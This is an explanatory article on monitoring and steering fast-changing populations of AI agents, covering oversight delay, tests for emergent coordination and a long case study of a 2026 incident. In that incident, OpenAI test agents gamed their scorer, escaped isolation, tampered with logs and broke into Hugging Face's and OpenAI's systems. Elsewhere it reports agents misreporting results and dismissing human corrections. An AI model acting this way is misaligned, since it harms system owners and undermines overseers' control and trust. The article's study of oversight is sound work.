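# Overseeing fast-changing populations of AI agents

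## Populations of AI agents and the work of overseeing them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may search the web, run code, edit files or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. Agents that can affect one another form a population. A population can behave in ways that nobody planned for any single agent in it. For example, a shortcut that one agent finds by chance may spread to the others, or pricing programs may settle on high prices without communicating. A pattern is a regularity of this kind in the group's behaviour. Overseeing a population means finding its patterns and changing the harmful ones. This is difficult because a population can adopt a pattern and drop it again before the people in charge notice it, let alone agree on a response.

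The concern goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. Its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that even if people can come to understand every machine they build, they may do so long after the machine has finished its task. He compared the overseer to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. In 2010, fast trading algorithms contributed to a crash that took about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, took up the question for AI agents. The report described groups of advanced agents as rare in February 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI had put about 10,000 such agents to work on one mathematical problem.

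### Agents and the populations they form

Some definitions of an agent are broader than others. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, count any autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals, which includes the pricing software at a petrol station. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of its own product, uses a narrower working definition of agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents in this narrower sense read and write ordinary language, so one can pick up a habit from another's notes. Pricing programs can't do this, and applying findings about them to AI agents requires taking that difference into account.

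Zhang and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and setting as well as its model. Two agents that run the same model may therefore act differently, so testing the model alone does not show how an agent will behave, let alone a group of agents.

A set of agents is a population if the agents can influence one another. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a customer-service agent, each with its own customers and no shared memory. The copies may all make the same mistake because they share a model, but they can't pass mistakes to one another, so they are not a population. They become one when the company gives them a common notes file. Agents in a population need not have the same owner or task, but whether they do matters a great deal for oversight, because it determines who can see their exchanges and who can give them orders.

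In the easiest arrangement to oversee, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents. Anthropic described a research product in which a lead agent drew up a plan and started three to five subagents at once, each of which searched separately and returned its findings. The lead agent could not redirect subagents while they ran, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another, so all communication went through the lead agent. Even so, early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and small changes to the lead agent altered the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. The hierarchy has also loosened since. According to the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents that the main agent has named can now message each other.

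Agents that work as peers under one owner have no such central point. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat, email and documents. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. Businesses also run populations of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that ClickUp, a software company, has an organisation chart that lists each of its agents by name, along with the employee responsible for making sure it works as intended. Such a chart shows who is responsible for each agent, but not which agents influence which others.

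The largest well-documented case is described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI set several groups of agents to work on different versions of it. The group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and 2.7 million messages between agents, or eight or nine messages a second. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 300 days without sleep to read them all, so a single owner can keep a complete record of such a population that nobody has read.

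In an open population, the agents belong to many owners. They meet on roads, in marketplaces and on the web, and no owner holds all the records or controls all the agents. Hammond and colleagues use the term "principal" for the party an agent acts for. Principals may want nearly the same thing, as when two self-driving cars need to avoid a collision, but in most dealings their interests overlap only in part. A private population can also become open. A company's purchasing agents, for example, are peers under one owner until they begin to bargain with a supplier's agents, after which the company sees only its own side of the exchange.

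### How agents influence one another

Messages are the most visible channel. Hammond and colleagues tested how content changes as it passes through a chain of models by having GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they asked it ten factual questions drawn from the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A stronger model would presumably lose less with each rewrite, but small losses still add up over a long enough chain.

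Agents in the AI Village built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded the reply in memory as evidence that the tool was useful, to be mentioned in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Kozobarich attributes errors like this to how the agents' memory works. Each agent regularly condenses its recent work into a summary, which later sessions start from, and the doubts attached to the original observation are lost.

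Agents can affect each other through shared files without exchanging messages. For example, two coding agents that edit the same file can spoil each other's work. Anthropic therefore advises users to give parallel sessions separate copies of the code, or to assign each agent in a team its own files. An overseer who reads only the agents' messages will miss these interactions.

AI agents that share a resource can exhaust it. GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, puts language models in charge of a common lake, a common pasture or a shared limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. When one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

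In markets, AI agents can interact through the prices they set. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and economists later found that adoption had raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted towards collusion. The evidence comes from margins because the programs exchanged no messages that anyone could have read. In a smaller case from 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

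### What can go wrong

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents whose objectives partly differ end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Conflict in this sense includes depleting a shared lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers acting together to keep prices high. It also threatens safety schemes in which one AI model checks another, which depend on the two not colluding.

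A driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on a rule, which they attribute to India, of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulations the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, whereas copies without this training failed twice. Each trained copy followed a sensible convention, so testing either one alone would have found no fault. Because the researchers created the clash on purpose, the result shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

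Behind the three failure modes the report places seven risk factors, which the authors describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A seller knows the faults of a used car and the buyer does not |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group | Errors build up as models rewrite each other's articles |
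| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour certain behaviour | Competition rewards deception or spite |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Two bots drive up the price of a textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others have reason to believe | A deal that would help both sides falls through |
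| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Agents that are harmless singly complete a harmful task together |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes for attack | A false belief planted in one agent spreads to others |

Other researchers have adopted the scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, gives multi-agent risks their own category and uses the same failure modes and factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors and makes the stronger claim that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. The driving experiment supports that claim for at least one kind of failure. How fast such phenomena arise is less settled. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists this among the questions it would fund research on in its call for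 proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*.

### Oversight in five steps

Overseers have to record what the agents do, detect changes, describe them, decide how to respond, and act. An invented case shows what each step involves.

An online shop has forty agents that answer complaints. They share a notes file where any agent can leave tips, and the shop scores each agent by how many complaints it closes. At 9:05 one agent closes a complaint before the customer has replied, its score rises, and it adds the trick to the notes. By 10:00 thirty agents are doing the same.

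The shop's system records every closure and every edit to the notes, with the time and the agent's name, but not which agents read which note. At 10:40 a program raises an alarm because the number of customers writing in a second time has doubled. The shop has now detected a problem, but a faulty batch of kettles would have produced the same alarm. An employee reads 25 of the closed complaints, sees that the agents closed them early, searches the notes and finds the tip. By 11:30 the employee can describe the pattern and name its probable source. Pausing all forty agents would end the early closures at once but leave every customer waiting, while deleting the tip alone would leave the agents with the same reward for closing early. At 12:15 the head of support decides to delete the tip and change the score, and an engineer has done both by 12:35.

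The oversight delay, the total time for all five steps, was three and a half hours. The pattern had reached three quarters of the agents in 55 minutes.

A weakness in one step weakens the steps after it. The employee could not have traced the tip if the system had kept no log of edits. If the shop had skipped the description and switched off the agent with the most repeat complaints, twenty-nine others would have carried on. The engineer's work also needs checking, since some agents may have copied the tip into their own memory. Further recording is the only way to tell whether the early closures stop.

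The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a more recent call for proposals, divides the work differently, into methods to "detect, attribute, discourage, and control" unsafe behaviour. In the five-step scheme, attribution (tracing a failure to particular agents or exchanges) is part of description, while discouraging and controlling are part of action. The foundation's list does not include recording, but the call covers it indirectly by requiring methods to work when overseers can observe only part of the population and the agents answer to several principals.

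### Monitoring and steering

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that examines agents' behaviour and can raise an alarm. In the shop, both the counting program and the employee were monitors. Monitoring covers the first three steps and produces knowledge about the population. Steering means changing what a population does by acting on its agents, its channels or its rules. Deleting the tip acted on a channel, and introducing the new score acted on a rule. A pause would have acted on the agents themselves. One program can both monitor and steer, for instance by raising an alarm about an agent and then halting it, but it can monitor well and steer badly.

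Wiener made the same distinction with a medical comparison. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, an operator who can stop a machine may not know until too late that it should be stopped.

Overseers can steer agents even when nothing has gone wrong. During the Navier–Stokes effort, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. Later, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the other groups. ClickUp also steers its agents without waiting for an alarm, by barring them from deleting anything.

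An order, however, may not change what agents do. Agents in the AI Village once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When the human organisers told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting and trusted their own logs, which were evidence only that they had searched. Another time, the agents voted a member out of a game after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real, but the agents did not reverse the vote, and one of them noted in its memory that the excluded agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

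## When a pattern ends or changes before anyone can respond

The online shop's overseers took three and a half hours to stop their agents from closing complaints early. The fix worked partly because the agents happened to still be doing this when it was applied. If the agents had stopped on their own at noon, the head of support would have been deciding at 12:15 what to do about a pattern that had already ended.

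### Pattern lifetime and oversight delay

A pattern's lifetime, L, runs from when an observer could first recognise the pattern until it ends, changes into another kind of pattern or does irreversible harm, whichever comes first. The observer is imaginary, competent and able to see everything the agents do, so a pattern has a lifetime even if nobody is watching. In the shop, L would begin a little after 9:05, perhaps when a few other agents had copied the tip, because one early closure is not yet a regularity. L measures how long the pattern would last if the overseers left it alone, because otherwise every successful response would shorten the lifetime of the pattern it stopped.

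The oversight delay, T, starts at the same moment and adds up the time that the five steps take:

T = t(record) + t(detect) + t(describe) + t(decide) + t(act)

Tracking a pattern means keeping up with it well enough to change its course. Tracking fails when T exceeds L. A pattern is transient when L is short compared with T.

In the shop, counting from 9:05 for simplicity, recording took no time, the alarm came after 95 minutes, and the staff spent 50 minutes describing the problem, 45 deciding and 20 acting. Better detection alone could not have prevented the spread, because even an alarm at 9:05 would have left 115 minutes of human work, and the trick reached thirty agents in 55 minutes. The shop could have saved more time by changing the order of the steps. If someone had paused all the agents at 10:40 and read the complaints afterwards, T would have dropped to about two hours. The risk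 was that the complaints might have come from a faulty batch of kettles, and the shop would have shut down customer service unnecessarily.

Irreversible harm can make L much shorter than the time the pattern is visible. Suppose closing a complaint also permanently cancelled the customer's refund. L would then end with the first cancelled refund, minutes after the pattern began. A response at 12:35 would come far too late for that customer, even though the closures were still going on.

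Whether a pattern is transient depends on both how long it lasts and how often its overseer checks. A price war that lasts an hour is transient for an auditor who checks weekly, but long-lived for a program that checks prices every second.

### Other reasons for missing a pattern

Faster monitoring does not help overseers notice patterns that are hidden, rare or evasive. A hidden pattern leaves no trace in the overseers' records. Reading messages faster would have revealed nothing about the German petrol stations' pricing programs, for example, because there were no messages. A rare pattern is unlikely to appear in the sample that overseers read. If one complaint in ten thousand leads an agent to insult the customer, an employee who reads 25 complaints a day will probably never see an insult, even if they read the same 25 sooner. When a pattern is evasive, agents behave well whenever they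 think an employee is reading, however quickly that employee reads.

If the overseers would have caught a pattern had T been zero, with the same records, sample size and agents' knowledge of the monitor, then they missed it because it was transient. A pattern can also be both hidden and transient, as when two agents make a secret bargain and drop it a minute later. Catching that bargain requires better records as well as more speed.

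### How much a periodic reviewer misses

Suppose a reviewer looks at a population every four hours and sees only what is happening at that moment. The pattern in question lasts 27 minutes, a figure borrowed from a swarm of research agents at Google DeepMind, and is equally likely to begin at any time. The reviewer sees it only if it begins in the 27 minutes before a look. With 240 minutes between looks, the chance of that is 27/240, and so

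P(miss) = 1 − L/I = 1 − 27/240 ≈ 89%,

where I is the interval between looks and L is no longer than I. To cut the misses to 10%, the reviewer would have to look every half hour, and to rule them out, every 27 minutes.

The formula overstates the reviewer's chances because it assumes they recognise the pattern at a glance. They also need time to describe the pattern, decide what to do and act before it ends. On average, a successful look comes halfway through the pattern, with 13 and a half minutes left. If describing, deciding and acting take ten minutes in total, the look has to fall in the first 17 minutes, and the chance of a timely response is 17/240, or about 7%. If they take 115 minutes, as in the shop, a timely response is impossible.

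A reviewer is more likely to notice a pattern that repeats. If the pattern occurs 20 times at unrelated moments, the chance that the reviewer misses every occurrence is 0.8875 to the power of 20, or about 9%. The reviewer will probably learn that the pattern exists but never manage to interrupt it.

The calculation also assumes that the pattern's timing is unrelated to the reviewer's schedule. That may be false, for example if agents start in batches at midnight and the reviewer always looks at 2 a.m. Looking at random times, still once every four hours on average, avoids this problem and raises the chance of a miss only slightly, to 1/e^(27/240), which is still about 89%.

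### A perfect log, read a day late

A reviewer who can read records of past events does not have to be watching when they happen. If a log recorded every message, action and line of reasoning in a population, a reader who understood all of it could find any event, however rare or well hidden, even if each entry arrived 24 hours late. The reader could establish which agent started a pattern, which ones copied it and whom it harmed. The owner could then compensate the victims and change the agents' training.

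The log makes accountability possible, but its reader can't influence a pattern that lasts less than a day. The reader can still influence slower patterns, and short ones that recur. A rule changed on Tuesday can prevent a repeat on Wednesday if the two patterns are similar enough for the new rule to cover both. It is also unclear whether a late log deters anyone. An employee may behave well today for fear of tomorrow's audit, but an agent whose run ends tonight won't be there for it, so any deterrent has to work through the people who own and train the agents.

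In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its staff used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. They learned which credentials the intruders had touched and what damage was real, but they could not undo the agents' access to private data.

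### The Hugging Face incident

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know what the agents were doing. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about one in twenty ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they shared one internal service, a store of software packages, and used it to post messages to each other.

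The following sequence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Others soon found such notes and added their own. | No known reaction |
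| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | At about this time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the improvised board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
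| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the store. | After an alert on 5 July, responders found the break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it. This erased the board as a side effect. |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up new boards in the rebuilt store. | OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July. |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. | No known reaction |
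| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | The board was still in place. | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37. |
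| 20 July | Responders disabled the board. | OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. |

The final step happened almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts it from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

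METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They also reconstructed the times of individual actions, so the hours below are approximate.

The main board began at about 23:00 on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the early messages were questions or attempts to solve the tasks properly. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving anything, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to fool the scorer.

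At about 04:40 on 11 July, an agent found a way to obtain private files from Hugging Face, where the others hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds joined at around noon, when the main aim was to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. One agent managed this at about 16:00, and the board's agents then turned to spreading through the company's network. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR could not find out why, though it suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity had therefore fallen well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

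To estimate how readily agents joined the attack, METR looked at the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them quickly took part, although some may have done so only briefly. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the most common reason in their chains of thought was curiosity about the scorer. An overseer who studied these agents on 10 July would have described a population absorbed in cheating on a test, and that description would have been out of date by the following afternoon.

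Tracking clearly failed here. The attack lasted about two days, and agents were downloading private datasets on the first morning. Copying private data can't be undone, so L was at most a few hours. OpenAI began to stop the runs eight and a half days after the attack started. Hugging Face's response took about two days, which ended the attack but was too late to prevent the loss.

The attack was not rare, and OpenAI held most of the evidence, including the agents' chains of thought and the board itself. It is harder to say whether the attack was evasive. Many agents wanted to alter the record of their own actions, and METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. It also maintains that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors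 rely on. So the agents were mostly not hiding from the people responsible for them, who could have read what the agents were doing.

### Short-lived topics on a long-lived board

Whether the agents' behaviour was transient depends on what counts as the pattern. The first message board entry dates from 12 May and responders disabled the last board on 20 July, which may seem too long a period to call transient.

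| Description of the pattern | When it applied | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages in the package store | 12 May to 5 July, and again from 8 to 20 July | 54 days, then 12 days |
| Most agents on the board are working on ways to fool the scorer | Evening of 9 July to early 11 July | A day and a half |
| Most agents on the board are attacking Hugging Face | 11 July to early 12 July | Under a day |
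| The attackers are mainly trying to run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Around noon to 16:00 on 11 July | Four hours |

An overseer with a delay of one week could have tracked only the pattern in the top row. Some of the agents' habits lasted longer than the topics they discussed. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. METR found that a later group, which came across the board after most of the original agents had gone, took up the practice and signed many more messages than the first group had.

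Agents began using a new board within two days of the restart, even though the responders of 5 July had erased the earlier one. OpenAI points to training as the explanation. It had trained the research model while agents could use the earlier board, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. If that is right, the model was still disposed to create a board after the responders removed the first. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, says instead that the agents had left notes, which their successors read after the restart. More detailed accounts make this unlikely for the main board. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild had erased every message, and the agent that started the main board seems to have come up with the idea by itself.

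So L has no value until someone has chosen a description, and an overseer can make any pattern look slow by describing it vaguely enough. But vague descriptions are less useful for deciding what to do. "Agents are communicating" stays true for weeks but gives little reason to intervene, because OpenAI trains its agents to communicate and wants them to do so in many tasks. "Agents are copying private data from Hugging Face" is a reason to stop everything immediately and call the victim, but an overseer can give that description only hours before the damage is done, or after it.

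The best description for oversight is probably the broadest one that still justifies a response. In this case, it could have been "agents that should be isolated are using an unapproved channel to help each other get around restrictions". That was true by 26 May and for most of the next eight weeks, and it would have justified stopping the runs. The responders of 27 June came close to this description when they linked the suspicious traffic to a test run and a message board. They didn't need to know that the agents would turn to Hugging Face two weeks later.

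### Was speed the problem?

Several commentators have concluded that speed had little to do with the failure. WeLiveSecurity argues that the timeline disproves the idea of a lightning-fast attack and that the failure was human. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Jackson and Ford also stress that OpenAI had several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May.

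A team at OpenAI saw the board in late May, about six and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. A company that took two weeks to describe a problem, decide and act could have shut down the board in June if it had started from the first sighting. Responders identified the board again on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response still did not know that it existed or what the agents' messages meant. They repaired a break-in and let the tests resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It noticed the damaged infrastructure before it recognised that the behaviour of a population of agents had changed.

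The company had also chosen to run the tests with less protection than its products have. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment after the incident in which the models ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Their tendency to break into infrastructure fell, and the largest drop was more than 100-fold. According to a New York Times report, two employees had told executives months before the incident that new models were not being properly monitored during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces the opening of that report.

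All this shows that T was far longer than it had to be. The incident is still a tracking failure, because T includes delays caused by people not passing on a warning or deciding to let a run continue. T can exceed L because the agents are fast or because the organisation is slow, and for most of these ten weeks the organisation was slow. Even the attack lasted long enough to be noticed. A reviewer who checked the board every four hours would have seen it several times on 11 July.

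Speed did matter at some points, though. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server released private data for the first time, and 26 minutes later an agent posted the company's credentials on the board for all the others to use. On 19 July, people at OpenAI took an alarm seriously but still needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of a cluster of machines. An organisation that had escalated every earlier warning would have avoided the events of that day, but once they were under way, the responders were too slow to keep up with the agents.

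OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought, and it calculates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had tuned its monitors on this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new pattern.

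Its new procedure sets a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been ample time to respond to the board and to most of the changes of topic between 8 and 13 July, but it is more than twice the 26 minutes in which the credentials reached the board. A pattern that lasts 27 minutes could also end before the procedure requires anyone to stop it.

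## What makes a pattern belong to the group and not to its members

An overseer who finds thirty agents doing the same harmful thing needs to know why before choosing a response. If they all run the same model and have met the same situation, cutting off their messages will change nothing. If one agent gave the others the idea, cutting off messages may stop it spreading. If the agents have worked out a plan together and the overseer switches one of them off, the rest may take over its part.

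### Emergence and three causes of similar behaviour

An emergent pattern arises from interaction between agents, and nobody built it into the individual agents. One way to check for emergence is to rerun the same agents with the same models, instructions and tasks, but with no way of affecting one another. If the pattern still appears, it isn't emergent. In the online shop, some of the forty agents would probably have discovered early closing on their own because the score rewarded it, so the trick itself did not depend on the group. The speed of its spread did, because thirty agents working separately would hardly have discovered it within the same hour.

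A group that does better than its members is not necessarily more than their sum, though people often infer emergence this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, whereas agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but much of this advantage came from being free to search more of the code. Roughly half of its finds lay outside the parts that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search, and within those parts the two methods did about equally well.

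Similar behaviour among agents can have three causes. Agents that share a model may react alike to the same situation without influencing each other. One agent may influence another, as when an agent copies a tip from a shared file. Or the agents may coordinate, meaning that each chooses its action based on what the others are doing or will probably do. Coordinated agents may also act differently from each other, as when they divide up the work.

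Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes a similar distinction for cases where many agents start to misbehave at once. The misbehaviour may spread from agent to agent, or something in their shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website, may trigger it in each agent separately. The second route doesn't require messages between agents, so an overseer who looks only for a chain of transmission won't find one.

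### Two identical agents that never communicate

Suppose two copies of an agent run on separate machines. Both get the task of building a game, and both give their first piece of work the same unusual name. The match comes from the model and the task, but someone who saw only the two records might suspect an agreement. An experimenter could test for one by changing one copy's instructions and checking whether the other then behaves differently. It won't, because the two have no contact.

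The case becomes harder if each copy knows that the other exists and that both will earn a reward only if they pick the same name. Each may then choose the most obvious name because it expects the other to do so. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. The copies are coordinating without exchanging messages, because each choice depends on a belief about the other agent. The experimenter could detect this by telling one copy that it is working alone and seeing whether its choice changes. A fair separation test must therefore remove the agents' expectations about each other as well as their messages.

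### Riedl's test for coordination

Overseers can rarely rerun a population under changed conditions, so it would help to recognise coordination from records alone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a statistical test based on synergy. Synergy is information about an outcome that several agents provide together but none provides alone.

The starting point is mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For two agents, X₁ and X₂, a method called partial information decomposition splits what they reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

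I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails at random, and the outcome is whether they match. Neither pick alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so the pair carries one bit of synergy. Now suppose the agents are clones that always make the same pick, and the outcome is which side they picked. Either agent's pick alone determines the outcome, so the pair carries one bit of redundancy and no synergy. The two identical agents with no contact therefore have zero synergy, as they should.

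Riedl tested groups of ten agents with a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and don't know the group's size. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reason identically, they overshoot together and then undershoot together. They also can't hit a target such as 203, because ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To succeed reliably, the agents have to differ in complementary ways.

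The analysis began by working out how far each guess lay above or below an equal share of the target. Adding these deviations gives the group's error for the round. Riedl then calculated three things:

- For every pair of agents, how much synergy their current deviations carry about the pair's deviations in the next round. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
- How well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of how well each agent's deviation predicts it. In symbols, S = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁), where V is the group's error and Xₖ is the deviation of agent k. A positive S means that the whole predicts its own future better than its parts do, even when added up.
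- How well any three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether the third adds anything to the best pair.

Short games can produce high scores by luck, so Riedl compared the results with scrambled versions of the same data. One method swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifted the agents' sequences in time, which preserves each agent's own habits but breaks the timing between agents. A score counts as evidence only if it exceeds the scores from the scrambled data.

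The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The control groups received only the rules and advice on guessing. The second set also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third included personas and also told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

The first two measures exceeded the scrambled baseline in all three conditions, so even the control groups showed some synergy, but it did not move them towards the goal. Three agents' deviations predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, and there the third agent added nothing to what the best pair predicted. Stable differences between agents, such as some always guessing low, were more common with personas and most common in the third condition. Yet the three conditions did not differ significantly in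 how often the groups won. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a team needs a common aim as well as members who contribute different things.

The evidence is limited. On the second measure, only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, which is no more than chance would produce. The effect appears when the results of hundreds of games are pooled. All the results also come from one task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour. The method can thus show that a certain kind of agent tends to coordinate under certain instructions, but an overseer could hardly use it to determine whether a particular group coordinated on one occasion, because a transient pattern may leave only one short record.

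Group size is another obstacle. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the full calculation becomes intractable for six or more agents, which is why Riedl used pairs and triplets. The test could therefore miss coordination that appears only in larger subgroups.

Oversight needs a broader definition of "emergent" than the one Riedl and Rosas propose, which reserves the word for behaviour that carries synergy about outcomes relevant to the task. When thirty agents copy a cheat from a shared file, watching one of them reveals what the others are doing, so the information is mostly redundant. But the spread still depended on interaction, and the overseer still has to stop it. So although a high synergy score is a sign of coordination, a group with a low score may still be harmful.

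### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

In one of Anthropic's experiments, thirty agents running the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They had a forum, so they could have copied each other. A writing exercise gives clearer evidence of a shared cause. With no guidance about subject matter, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", and agents in separate runs presumably had no way to influence each other. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and models, but still less than people would in the same situation.

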